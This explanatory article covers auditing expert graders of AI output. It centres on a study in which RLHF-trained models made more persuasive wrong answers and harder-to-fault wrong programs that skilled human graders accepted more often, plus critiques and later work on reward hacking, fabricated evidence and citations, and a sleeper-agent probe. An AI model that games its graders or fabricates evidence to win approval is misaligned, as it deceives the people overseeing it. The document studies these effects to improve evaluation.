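# Checking expert graders against tests, answer keys and later results

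## How an audit of expert graders works and what it measures

An audit of expert graders tests people who judge work done by other people or by machines. The auditor gives them work that can be checked another way, such as by running a program, consulting an answer key or waiting for an experiment to finish, and counts how often their verdicts are wrong. Medical researchers have long run such studies on laboratory tests and on the doctors who read scans. The need is more recent in artificial intelligence, where developers let experts decide whether automatic graders work, so the experts' mistakes become part of the standard by which the developers measure everything else.

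An expert grader is a person with relevant skill who judges whether a piece of work is correct or good. Expert graders range from practising physicians to computer science students who know Python well, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing who did the grading. A re-grade is an expert's judgement of work that an automatic grader or another person has already scored.

### Why experts stand behind automatic graders

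AI developers need verdicts on more outputs than people can read, so they use models as graders. One kind, a rubric scorer, reads an answer beside a list of criteria and decides whether the answer meets each one. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, used the language model GPT-4.1 this way to check 3,474 medical summaries against 41,180 written criteria, with a separate request for each criterion. Developers also use reward models, which learn from people's past verdicts to predict how people would rate a new output.

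The usual way to check an automatic grader is to compare its verdicts with those of experts. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of test conversations about health, includes 60,896 physician grades on 29,511 model responses for this purpose. For *ClawTrack* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents, three annotators with backgrounds in software engineering, data analysis and compliance auditing scored 50 steps of agents' work. The automatic grader's agreement with them had a kappa of 0.851 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.874 among the three annotators. The researchers concluded that the grader performs about as well as a single human annotator. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's set of professional tasks, the automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of agents on professional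 tasks, calls the agreement among its human raters the "ceiling" for the automatic grader. These comparisons measure how closely automatic graders match people, but not how often those people are right.

That second distance matters more once developers train a model on the grader's scores. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model produces more of whatever the grader scores highly, including errors that the grader misses.

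This effect is optimisation pressure, and Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured it on automatic graders in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the rubric scorer, then had three stronger models judge the same answers. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and computed the share, weighted by importance, that all three stronger judges rejected. That share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When they trained with a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately put known biases into a grader to watch a model find them.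 Their reason was that exploitation in ordinary training is often subtle and mixes several biases at once.

Mahmoud and colleagues say that their three stronger judge models are "not ground truth", but found that the panel matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other. They therefore check the weak grader against the stronger models and the stronger models against people, with no further check on the human grades.

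It is less obvious whether a model optimised against an automatic grader also learns to fool human experts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to think it does and reasons to doubt it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model stands in for human raters, and because it imitates them, it inherits their weaknesses. If people fall for confident arguments, the reward model will tend to reward those arguments, and a model that learns to exploit this will have learned something that also works on people. However, the model never sees the experts' own verdicts during training, so what it learns from the automatic grader has to carry over to human readers, who can reject bad output if they spot it. To find out whether the experts are fooled, an auditor needs a verdict on each output from a source other than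 the two graders.

### The procedure and its sources of truth

The auditor starts by choosing tasks with a reference label, which is the verdict the auditor treats as true. A task is checkable if the auditor can get this label independently of the grader's opinion. It is uncheckable if no label exists, or if getting one would take too long or be too expensive. The auditor collects outputs for the chosen tasks, hides the labels, and gives the outputs to expert graders, who accept or reject each one using their usual time, tools and instructions. The auditor then reveals the labels and sorts the outputs into four groups: right and accepted, right and rejected, wrong and accepted, and wrong and rejected.

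Labels come from several places, and they differ in what they cost and how long they take.

- Hidden tests suit computer programs. The auditor runs the program on inputs that the expert has not seen and compares the results with the correct ones, which takes real labour to set up and seconds to repeat. APPS, the set of programming problems that Wen and colleagues used, has 34 such tests per problem on average.
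- An answer key yields its label at once, but someone has to write it. For QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, three to five people without a time limit settled each answer.
- A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a mathematical argument in a formal language. The check itself is usually fast, while translating an ordinary proof into that language can occupy specialists for weeks or much longer.
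- Planted errors are mistakes that the auditor puts into work on purpose. They cost little, and the label exists before the expert begins. For *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers had one language model insert errors into medical answers that another had written.
- Later results, such as the outcome of an experiment or the course of a patient's illness, cost whatever the experiment or the follow-up costs and can take months or years to arrive.

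An auditor who plants errors also needs known-good controls, which are pieces of work known to be correct and mixed in without labels. Without them, an expert who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Medicine has standard terms for this kind of comparison. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist of 30 items that every report of a diagnostic accuracy study should contain, calls the method under study the index test. It calls the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition the reference standard, and keeps the term "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors. The distinction is also useful in audits of graders, since a test suite can reject a correct program and an answer key can contain a mistake. The QuALITY key is itself a human judgement, made by several people without time pressure, so an audit against it compares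 hurried readers with unhurried ones.

### Three error measures

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that the grader rejects. The wrong share of accepted work is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which depends on the grader's two error rates and on how much of the incoming work was wrong.

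Names for these quantities vary enough to mislead readers. Many AI papers call the false acceptance rate the false positive rate, because "positive" there means a verdict of "correct". A medical reader who thinks of the error as the disease would call an accepted wrong output a false negative. The denominator also varies. Mahmoud and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini had 10.3% false positives, 6.8% false negatives and 82.9% agreement with the stronger judges in medicine. These add up to 100%, so the 10.3% is a share of all criteria. A false acceptance rate is a share of only the criteria that the answers failed, so it must be higher than 10.3%.

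Suppose an auditor gives experts 200 outputs. The reference labels mark 80 as wrong and 120 as right. The counts for this invented audit are below.

| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Right outputs | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The experts accepted 24 of the 80 wrong outputs, a false acceptance rate of 30%. They rejected 12 of the 120 correct outputs, a false rejection rate of 10%. Of the 132 outputs they accepted, 24 (18%) were wrong.

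Eighty wrong outputs are a sample, and another eighty would have given a somewhat different count. The 95% Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty. For an observed share p among n outputs, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With p = 0.30 and n = 80, the Wilson interval runs from about 21% to 41%. Statisticians often prefer it to the simpler "plus or minus" formula because it still gives a sensible range when the count is very small. For example, an expert who catches all 20 wrong outputs has an observed false acceptance rate of zero. The simple formula would also give an uncertainty of zero, while the Wilson interval extends to 16%.

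Now let the same experts grade the work of a weaker system, or of the same system on harder tasks, so that 70% of the outputs are wrong. If both error rates stay the same, the experts accept 42 of the 140 wrong outputs and 54 of the 60 right ones. About 44% of what they accept is now wrong, though they judge exactly as well as before. In general, with w for the share of incoming work that is wrong, a for the false acceptance rate and r for the false rejection rate:

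wrong share of accepted work = wa / (wa + (1 − w)(1 − r)).

In this formula, a higher false rejection rate raises the share of accepted work that is wrong, even when graders accept the same number of wrong outputs. If the experts in the first audit had still accepted 24 wrong outputs but rejected half of the right ones, they would have accepted only 60 right ones, and the wrong share of accepted work would have risen from 18% to 29%.

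Many studies give only overall accuracy, which hides most of this. The experts in the example are right on 82% of the outputs in the first case and 76% in the second, although their skill is the same in both. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of automatic diagnosis from breathing sounds, reports the same problem in its field, where a single metric also reflects the mix of sick and healthy cases, and many of the studies gave too few figures for the reviewers to rebuild the four counts.

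It is a strong assumption that both error rates stay the same. Bossuyt and colleagues call it well established that the corresponding rates for medical tests "are not fixed test properties" and that they vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. Harder tasks may produce errors that are harder to see, and so can training against a grader, because the errors that remain are the ones the grader missed. Transfer is the question of whether an error rate measured on one set of tasks holds on another, and it is hardest to answer when the second set can't be checked.

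### Why agreement is not accuracy

When there are no reference labels, researchers usually give the same work to several experts and report how often they agree. Suppose three experts each grade the 200 outputs above, and all three accept the same 24 wrong outputs and reject the same 12 right ones. They agree on every item, so kappa is 1, yet each accepts 30% of the wrong work. Now suppose two experts have these same error rates but make their mistakes independently. They would agree on only about 72% of the items, so they would look much less reliable despite being just as accurate. They would also be more useful to an auditor, because their disagreements show which outputs to check.

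Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that when two experts disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but when they agree completely, no possible score can be ruled out, from all correct to all wrong. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians judged whether AI responses met each of 911 criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them. If every criterion has a correct verdict, exactly one physician is wrong on each of the other 24.4%, so their average error rate is at least 12.2%. It could be far higher, because the agreement rate doesn't show how often both were wrong. A further review settled the disputed items before the verdicts became the reference for choosing an automatic grader, but a mistake that both physicians made on an item outside that review would have entered the reference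 unnoticed. The human raters in *MKA* agreed 99.8% of the time, so by the same arithmetic their average error rate is at least 0.1%, with no useful upper limit.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, use the social-science distinction between reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity, which is whether the result is correct. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had labelled data or managed such work, and found that teams often rely on agreement between annotators as their main sign of quality. Agreement can mislead, they note, because annotators may misread the concept in the same way, start from the same flawed assumption, or follow an ambiguous instruction alike. Lack of skill can also produce agreement. *Beyond Agreement* (2025), on the labelling of educational data, describes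 work that compared annotators with expert labels instead of with one another, and in which high agreement sometimes hid superficial judgements.

Agreement between graders is easily mistaken for evidence that their scores are correct. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) reports that three people's scores for students' answers correlated at 0.949, and treats this as strong evidence of "a reliable and valid reference standard". The correlation supports the claim of reliability. One way to check validity would have been to run the commands the students had written.

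Agreement between experts has some value as evidence. If a question has a right answer, low agreement proves that at least one expert is making errors. Experts who work separately and have different training are also less likely to share a blind spot, but measuring how much less likely requires reference labels.

### What the auditor fixes in advance

A grader's error rate depends on the grading conditions, so the auditor has to choose those conditions before grading starts and report them. QUADAS-3, a February 2026 tool for judging bias in medical accuracy studies, includes a similar step. As the University of Bristol describes it, reviewers define the ideal accuracy trial for their question before they assess any real one.

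An audit is a better guide to real grading when graders have the time and tools they would have at work. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a question about a long text and ten minutes for a program, whereas the experts in *GDPval* took over an hour on average for each comparison. A false acceptance rate from a three-minute reading is a poor guide to what a careful professional would miss in an hour, and a rate from an hour-long reading could mislead just as easily if the professional has only three minutes. Wen and colleagues also let their programming graders write test cases and run the code, as a working programmer would. A study that showed them only the program's text would have measured a different skill.

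Payment affects how carefully graders check and which way they lean when unsure. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $2 for "unsure" and $1 for a wrong verdict given with full confidence. They wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn that the stated confidences are therefore not true probabilities. They also had to decide which answers counted as accepting the output. Graders could answer 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and only answers above 50% counted. If "unsure" had counted too, every false acceptance rate in the study would have been the same or higher, so an auditor who sets the threshold after seeing the labels can pick the one that gives the result they want.

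Blinding means keeping from the graders any information that could sway them, such as the reference label or the source of the work. Experts who know that a text comes from a machine, or from a particular company's model, may read it more harshly or more kindly. Wen and colleagues did not tell their graders whether an output came from the model before or after training, and let each person see a question only once. The experts in *GDPval* compared unlabelled pieces of work. Removing labels does not always hide the source, since a practised reader may recognise a model's style. In a re-grade, the existing score must also stay hidden. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators with experience of business school grading wrote their own checklist and scored each answer before the software showed them the automatic grade. Blinding also matters for the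 people who establish the reference standard, and Bossuyt and colleagues ask studies to report whether those people knew the result of the index test. An adjudicator who reads the experts' verdicts before settling a disputed answer key may be swayed towards them.

The precision of the estimated false acceptance rate depends on the number of wrong outputs, 80 of the 200 in the example, because experts can falsely accept only outputs that are wrong. With 20 wrong outputs and the same observed rate of 30%, the Wilson interval would run from 15% to 52%, which is consistent with both a careful panel and one that guesses at random. With 320 wrong outputs, it would run from 25% to 35%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many wrong outputs.

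An audit takes longer when the system being graded makes few errors. If only one output in ten is wrong, the auditor has to label 800 outputs to find 80 errors, and the experts would need 800 hours to grade them all at an hour each. The auditor can save most of those hours by labelling the outputs first and giving the experts a sample with a higher share of wrong ones. This works because the rate of missed errors is measured only on wrong outputs and the rate of false alarms only on correct ones. The auditor then puts the true share of wrong outputs into the formula above. However, experts who notice that half of what they see is wrong may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The auditor must also draw the wrong outputs at random from all the wrong ones, because a selection of obvious errors would make the experts look more accurate than they are.

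Several verdicts on the same output give less information than the same number of verdicts on different outputs. If five experts each grade the same 16 wrong outputs, the audit has 80 verdicts but only 16 different errors, and a confidence interval that treats the 80 verdicts as independent will be too narrow.

Even in medicine, where the checklist has existed since 2003, researchers often leave these things out. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* surveyed 114 accuracy studies in *European Radiology*. Fewer than one in five explained how the sample size was chosen, and fewer than one in five printed the table of four counts.

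## Graders of programs and reading answers before and after a model is trained on human approval

In 2024, Wen and colleagues measured how often people accept a language model's wrong answers before and after the model is trained to win human approval. The study, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, seems to be the first to make that comparison with real graders and independent reference labels. After training, the graders accepted many more wrong answers, while the model got hardly any better at the tasks. Three other researchers, who did not repeat the part of the study with human graders, later found faults in the training code that leave it unclear whether ordinary training would have the same effect.

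### Three rewards and two tasks

The study separates three ways of scoring an output. True correctness is what the developer wants, measured here by an answer key or a full set of tests. The human verdict is one person's judgment, made in limited time. The training proxy is the automatic grader that stands in for that person during training. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether the human verdict would rise with the proxy while true correctness stayed the same.

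Their reading task uses QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They cut each question's four options to two, the right answer and the wrong answer that had drawn the most votes. The model chooses one and writes an argument for it. A grader who guessed at random would be right half the time. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program for an APPS problem, and the program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

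The starting models were Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, both small even by 2024 standards. The researchers first trained them to imitate existing arguments and reference programs, then used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train them further against a proxy for human approval.

For reading, the researchers tried two reward models as proxies. One learned from 8,525 human evaluations of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and pick the better reply. No comparable set of human verdicts existed for programs, so the researchers ran a pilot to see how their graders worked. The graders wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded a program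 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests, which were the two that the most programs from the starting model had passed. This proxy's verdicts correlated with the graders' at 0.59, nearly as well as the graders' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The full test suite correlated with the graders' verdicts at only 0.49, so the proxy predicted what people would accept better than it predicted correctness.

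### Who the graders were

The 35 reading graders came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The ten programming graders were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, and some had entered programming competitions.

Wen and colleagues initially hired 45 readers and 20 programmers and gave each of them ten practice items. They then dropped readers with very low accuracy, especially those who just agreed with the model, and programmers who submitted verdicts in the style of ChatGPT or wrote careless tests. This screening removed some of the people who were easiest to fool, so an unscreened group would probably have done worse.

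The graders were skilled but were not leading specialists, and they had little time. A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,700 words, so a grader would have to read more than 1,200 words a minute, several times the normal speed, to finish it in three minutes. The readers had to search for the relevant lines instead. The programmers had ten minutes each and could run the code. The researchers list as a limitation that they did not vary the graders' ability, so the study does not show how much better a specialist with an afternoon would do.

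### What the graders accepted

For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and collected verdicts on the outputs of both the starting model and the trained model. On 200 of the questions, the models were either both right or both wrong, with the two cases balanced. On the other 50, only one model was right. The researchers later reweighted the verdicts so that the overall figures would match the normal mix of questions.

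The false acceptance rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training can change which questions a model fails, so without this restriction a higher rate might have meant only that the remaining failures were on harder questions. With it, the graders face the same questions both times and only the model's text differs.

| Task and training proxy | False acceptance rate, before and after | All wrong verdicts, before and after | Change in approval |
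|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

True correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape a model's behaviour, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The paper cites the study as support for its own account. Even before training, the readers were wrong on more than 40% of the answers, close to the 50% expected from guessing. After training with the task's own reward model, they were wrong on 58.5%.

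The totals also suggest that most of the added mistakes were wrong outputs accepted. If the share of right outputs stays fixed, as it nearly did, the change in approval is the rise in wrong outputs accepted minus the rise in right outputs rejected, and the change in total errors is the sum of those two rises. Adding the two changes and halving the result gives the rise in wrong outputs accepted. In programming, this rise was about 14 points of all outputs, with almost no change in right programs rejected. With the general reward model, wrong answers accepted rose by about 8 points and right answers rejected fell by about 1. With the reward model for the task, wrong answers accepted rose by about 11 points and right answers rejected rose by about 5.

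The sample is large enough to show an effect but too small to measure its size precisely. About 100 questions per task had two wrong outputs. With one verdict counted per question, the 95% Wilson intervals for the first reading comparison are 32% to 51% before training and 55% to 74% after. For programming, they are 22% to 39% and 38% to 58%, which barely overlap. Variation between graders adds more uncertainty. Nine of the ten programmers made more errors on the trained model's work, but with so few people the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the readers, 71% made more errors after the model was trained with the task's own reward model, and 76% did after it was trained with the general one. Both p-values were 0.003.

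The researchers also checked whether the graders had tried less hard on the second set, and there is no sign that they did. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the starting model's, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model's. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, which is weaker evidence because differences in effort may not show when everyone reaches the time limit.

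After the model was trained on human approval, readers were more likely to accept a wrong answer with 100% confidence. Programmers were more likely to accept a wrong program with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew that solutions to hard problems can have hidden bugs.

### How wrong programs passed the graders' own tests

Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a grader wrote. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the grader's tests, usually three to five, although those tests had not appeared in its training.

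The proxy may explain this. It rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, even if they failed on everything else, and the graders also tested simple inputs. A program that handles small, ordinary cases but fails on large or unusual ones satisfies both, so graders learn little from running a third easy test on a program that has already passed two.

Training also left the wrong programs with fewer helper functions, which are short named pieces of code that each do one job, and more complex control flow. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests for its problem, and graders could easily find the mistake in a single helper function. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%. It consisted of nested loops that were hard to follow, so graders wrote their own tests instead, and the program passed all of them.

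Graders also liked to look first for code that would crash in special cases. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program referred to the two previous customers without checking that there were any, and graders noticed this at once. The trained model's program was also wrong but had no such obvious error, and it passed all five tests that one grader wrote for it.

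In the reading task, both models invented evidence. The starting model's inventions were often irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched from one option to the other. The trained model's arguments consistently supported its choice, and its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, it supported the wrong answer with what looked like quotations from economic studies, including dollar amounts. A grader replied that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The grader could have checked the quotations against the passage, which was on the screen.

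One-sided arguments can mislead people even when the model hasn't been trained on human approval. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged answers from a model that was right half the time. The study measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest when the explanation gave only arguments for the answer and lowest when it gave arguments for and against. The QuALITY graders saw only arguments for the model's choice, both before and after training. This may help explain why their error rates were so high before training, but it can't explain why the rates rose afterwards.

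### Training on correctness instead

If the proxy's faults caused the rise in the false acceptance rate, the rate should rise less when a model is trained on true correctness. Wen and colleagues tested this by training models with the answer key and the full APPS tests as the reward, and had people grade the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than it had with the proxies.

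In this control, the programming result is more informative than the reading result, because graders of programs became more confident and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct. In reading, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing because it had not been rewarded for arguing well, and many graders chose "unsure", which counts as a rejection. Some of the low false acceptance rate in reading therefore reflects weak arguments rather than an improvement in the graders' ability to tell right from wrong.

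Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make its work harder to grade. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment at OpenAI, in which a model trained on school mathematics problems was rewarded only for the right final answer. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge solutions from the start of training, from after 3,000 steps and from after 7,000 steps. They could reliably tell right from wrong at the start, but became slower and less accurate with the later solutions. The model had begun to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its text became largely unintelligible. The experiment measured overall accuracy, so the extra mistakes may have been rejections of correct solutions that the contractors couldn't follow. Graders can lose accuracy because work is hard to read or because it is persuasive,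 and the two problems need different remedies.

### A detector that worked on a different kind of deception

When people miss errors, a developer might hope to find them by examining the model's internal activity. Researchers at Anthropic built a simple detector, called a probe, and tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model that some of them had earlier helped to train deliberately to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. To build the probe, they recorded the model's internal activity on two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers yes in one and no in the other. The difference between the two patterns of activity gives a direction, and the probe scores each new output by how far its pattern lies along that direction. The probe achieved 99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

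Wen and colleagues adapted the probe to their own models and replaced the single direction with a small neural network. They tried many settings and several layers of the model and reported the best result, which was hardly better than guessing. Picking the best of many attempts normally makes a detector look better than it is, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain the failure.

It is less certain what this result shows about the model. A sleeper agent has learned to treat triggered and untriggered requests differently, so a probe has a difference to detect. A small model that writes a wrong program may have no internal record that the program is wrong. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats a result like this one as a failure of the probe to carry over from one task to another, and says it doesn't prove that there is no internal signal. Either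 way, an auditor using a detector that works on deliberately trained deception can miss unintended errors.

### Faults in the training code

The study described its training as a "standard RLHF pipeline". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which they presented at ICLR in 2026. They had planned to build on the study but became suspicious when models they trained with its code gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that the original team released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

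Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to missing text. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the model. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples did not. GPT-4o is itself an automatic grader, but it chose the right answer more than 90% of the time when given the full story, so it could at least follow the texts.

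The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. They therefore couldn't check whether a quotation was genuine, and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The model in training usually couldn't determine the answer either, so it could raise its reward only by guessing and then arguing well, which is roughly what it learned to do.

The critics then fixed one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. After these changes, training on the same kind of proxy raised accuracy from 49% to 72% (36% to 70% in their appendix), whereas accuracy in the original had stayed at about 50%.

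A further run makes the cause less clear. The critics kept the new model and the new instructions but put the cuts back. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they expected, but reward hacking, which they define as a rising proxy with falling accuracy, did not return. In their summary, the critics attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing stories. But the stories were missing in this run too, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have played a part. The critics' definition is also narrower than what Wen and colleagues measured. A model whose accuracy stays at 50% while its arguments become more persuasive would not count as hacking under that definition, but it could still raise the graders' false acceptance rate.

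The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have favoured dense code, which could also explain why graders found the programs hard to read. The critics did not retrain the programming model, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The proxy reward for programming was also based on running the code on real tests, so it avoided the problem with the reward models, which lacked access to the source text.

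### The reply, and what is left of the result

The original team replied that the weak reward models were part of the design. They argued that real judges with little time can't check a long text for every answer, and that withholding the passage imitated this. They compared the set-up to earlier experiments in which human judges of debates also lacked the full story. They defended the shortened inputs by saying that popular training software commonly cuts long texts and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. They said they had never instructed or rewarded the model to deceive people, and they stood by the word "unintended", while accepting that intention is a matter of degree.

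The reply is partly convincing for the reward models, because human approval is a flawed signal and an experiment on its effects needs one. It is less convincing for the model in training, because imitating a hurried judge does not require hiding the story from the writer. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the judges in the earlier debate experiments had help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. Readers of the original study could not consider any of this, because the study mentions neither the cuts nor the missing passages.

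The critique therefore undermines the claim that ordinary training produces such outputs, at least on the reading task. A developer who found that nine in ten training examples lacked the information needed to answer them would fix the data before going further. How often and how far a properly built system would drift in the same direction is unknown. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows much about how strong the effect is in practice.

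The critique did not retest how people judged the outputs. The graders had the full passage or the means to run the program. They did not know which model had produced the work, and the reference labels did not depend on the training code. The same people, under the same conditions, accepted wrong work from one model much more often than from the other. The results still show that the false acceptance rate of skilled but hurried people can rise by 18 to 24 percentage points on the same questions when only the style of the wrong answers changes. It is uncertain how often real training would produce wrong answers in that style.

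### Later evidence, mostly from automatic judges

Newer studies support part of the mechanism. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) tracked wrong answers that a model occasionally gave before training. Answers that the automatic judge rewarded became the trained model's final answer in 26.0% of cases for a Qwen model and 20.7% for a Llama model, compared with 0.5% for answers the judge did not reward. The effect partly carried over to questions outside the training set. In an extreme run without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, one model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge rewarded.

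Models also invent evidence in settings other than faulty code. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for shifting a receiver's belief. Within 100 training steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six when the receiver was stubborn, on a test set drawn from the Old Bailey. That reward is cruder than human approval. Naboulsi compared released models before and after their makers' ordinary fine-tuning, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A simple scoring model given only the surface features of citations scored the fine-tuned versions higher 86% of the time, because they cited more. However, a preregistered prediction that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting failed. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven,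 and that simple obedience to a request for sources could explain the same figures.

Other results suggest that outputs that exploit one grader need not fool a better one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes models trained on medical consultations with a checklist reward. Checklist coverage rose by five points while the appropriateness of the answers fell by 28. Two AI judges without the checklist preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. Similarly, Mahmoud and colleagues found that their trained model won when strong AI judges used the rubric but lost when judges of the same class compared the answers without it. If physicians are at least as discerning as these judges, they would reject many of the trained models' answers, but neither comparison included physicians.

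Kirchner and colleagues provide the only evidence here from people judging a model's solutions at several stages of its training. In a more adversarial experiment, they trained a large model to write wrong solutions that a much smaller model would accept, then retrained the small model on those solutions and repeated the cycle. The mistakes became subtler with each round, and the contractors' accuracy on them fell, although the researchers warn that this part was a pilot with design flaws. They also trained the large model to write correct solutions that the small model would accept, and people judged those more accurately as the rounds went on. So both the large model's skill at fooling a weak automatic grader and its clarity carried over to people to some extent.

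A limited search, which may have missed one, found no study from 2025 or 2026 that gave domain experts outputs from successive stages of training and compared their verdicts with reference labels. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a design that would suit such a study. Every 20 training steps, it grades the model's answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge, and tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. The stronger judge is another AI model, so grading this often costs far less than it would with experts. A study would need roughly 115 wrong outputs from each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptance from 30% to 48%, about the size of the programming result. At an hour per output, three stages would take about 345 hours of expert time before adding any correct work as a control, compared with 150 hours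 for the entire human study by Wen and colleagues.

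## Code maintainers and automated tests: which of the two is wrong when they disagree

Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed every test. In a working software project, a maintainer, one of the programmers responsible for the code, decides whether to accept a change, and maintainers reject many changes that pass the tests. The maintainer may be rejecting good work or the tests may have missed a fault, and the disagreement alone does not show which. A March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, helps to distinguish the two cases. It mixed AI-written changes with human-written ones that maintainers had previously accepted.

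### How METR ran the reviews

The AI's work came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a bug report or request that a human programmer has since dealt with. An agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). An automatic grader then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some check that the patch solves the problem, and others check that the rest of the project still works.

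METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. Those three projects supply 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from the oldest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked on GitHub as usual, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR did not tell them where a patch came from. It also spread the attempts at each problem over separate rounds, and found no sign that the maintainers grew harsher or more lenient as they repeatedly reviewed the same problem.

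The agents' patches passed the tests more often than they satisfied the maintainers, by an average of 34.9 percentage points, or 24.2 after METR adjusted for how often the maintainers rejected good human work. Together these figures imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and about 23% also satisfied a maintainer, so the maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the patches that had passed. Press accounts differ because only some used the adjusted figure. LeadDev reported that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of the passing patches, depending on the model, while The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* put it at about half.

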